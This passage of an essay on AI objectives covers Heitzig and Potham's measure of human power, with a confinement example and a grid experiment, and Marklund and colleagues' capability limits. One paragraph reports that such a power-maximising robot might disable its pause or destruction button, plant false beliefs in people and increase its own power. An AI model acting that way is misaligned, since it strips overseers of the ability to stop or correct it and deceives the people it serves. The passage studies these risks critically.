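Someone who can achieve any one of 64 goals with certainty has 6 bits of power, and someone with 8 such goals has 3. The measure rewards reliability by squaring the chance of achieving each goal. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 0.

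Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power in a way that favours those who have least. For one moment in time, their rule amounts to taking the sum inside the logarithm for each person, adding up the reciprocals of these sums and keeping the total low. If a person's only remaining choice is between two certain outcomes, no gain to someone who already has at least that much power can make up for taking it away. The measure therefore discourages locking up a few residents for everyone else's benefit, which most welfare totals would allow. Above that minimum, gains to some people can make up for losses to others.

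This objective has a clear advantage in the confinement example. Children who have grown up indoors and don't want to see the park still gain power when it opens, because they might later want to visit it.

The system could still choose confinement. For example, 1,000 residents might each have 64 achievable goals when free and 8 when permanently confined, with a dead resident counted as having one fixed outcome, or 0 bits. The reciprocals sum to 15.6 if everyone is alive and free and 125 if everyone is alive and confined. Each death adds almost 1, so the system would choose permanent confinement only if it prevented at least 112 deaths. If deliveries, games and video calls raised each confined resident's achievable goals to 32, the sum for confinement would fall to 31.25, and preventing 16 deaths would be enough.

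These figures are invented, but the example shows that human power is also a proxy. Its measurement depends on a list of possible goals and on how finely the designer divides them. If the list contained thousands of things to do on a screen and only a few dozen outdoors, a well-equipped flat would score almost as high as a free city.

Heitzig and Potham have their system maximise power only softly, partly because their measure may omit important kinds of power. The system usually prefers better actions but sometimes takes others. In their experiment, an action with twice the shortfall of another is chosen 1/32 as often. Unlike a quantilizer, the system does not start from ordinary behaviour, so an extreme action is still the most likely choice if it scores best.

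An experiment tested the idea in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is almost the opposite of what the humanoids do in Williamson's story, and the robot needed no rule against confinement. But the grid had no dangers such as disease or traffic, so the robot never had to choose between the person's freedom and their safety.

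Heitzig and Potham find less reassuring behaviour in other situations. A robot that expects to be very helpful might disable its pause button, and it would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. It would provide the means of self-harm only to people it considered rational enough not to use them, which is stricter than Mill's treatment of the man at the bridge. Its research might also increase its own power faster than anyone else's. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that such a system might be safer than one that maximises welfare directly, and they call for independent attempts to find its flaws.

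### Limits on capability

All of these methods require designers to get something right in advance, whether a list of rights, a base policy or a set of possible goals. Marklund and colleagues consider the blunter remedy of limiting how well the agent can pursue its objective. Their agent balances its expected proxy score against a penalty for departing from policies chosen without any information about the environment or people's wishes. Giving the proxy less weight keeps the agent closer to those policies.

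Marklund and colleagues prove that with any information about what people want, however little, some combination of proxy and capability limit produces a better result than the best uninformed policy. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", because too much capability leads to catastrophe and too little achieves nothing. The theorem requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. It establishes that a suitable combination exists, but not how to find it or how large the benefit would be.

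In the model city, the system does no net harm until movement falls below 0.5, so the safe range is wide. But deaths keep falling until movement reaches 0, so the score doesn't show when to stop. Developers who end a model's training early have the same problem, and usually need another measure to determine when the proxy has stopped being helpful.

Limiting capability also gives up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but only if the system is allowed to find methods that people would not. They would prefer to reduce the risk without this loss. Their main candidate is to keep updating the objective while the agent works, using people's reactions, the agent's questions and whatever the agent can learn from its surroundings about what people want. They leave open when this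 would prevent a catastrophe.

The council faces a smaller version of the same choice. A system that controls only speed limits and ventilation cannot order a lockdown, and most residents would gladly accept that limit. But the system also cannot propose milder restrictions on movement, such as closing one dangerous junction at night, that might save lives and that residents might also accept.
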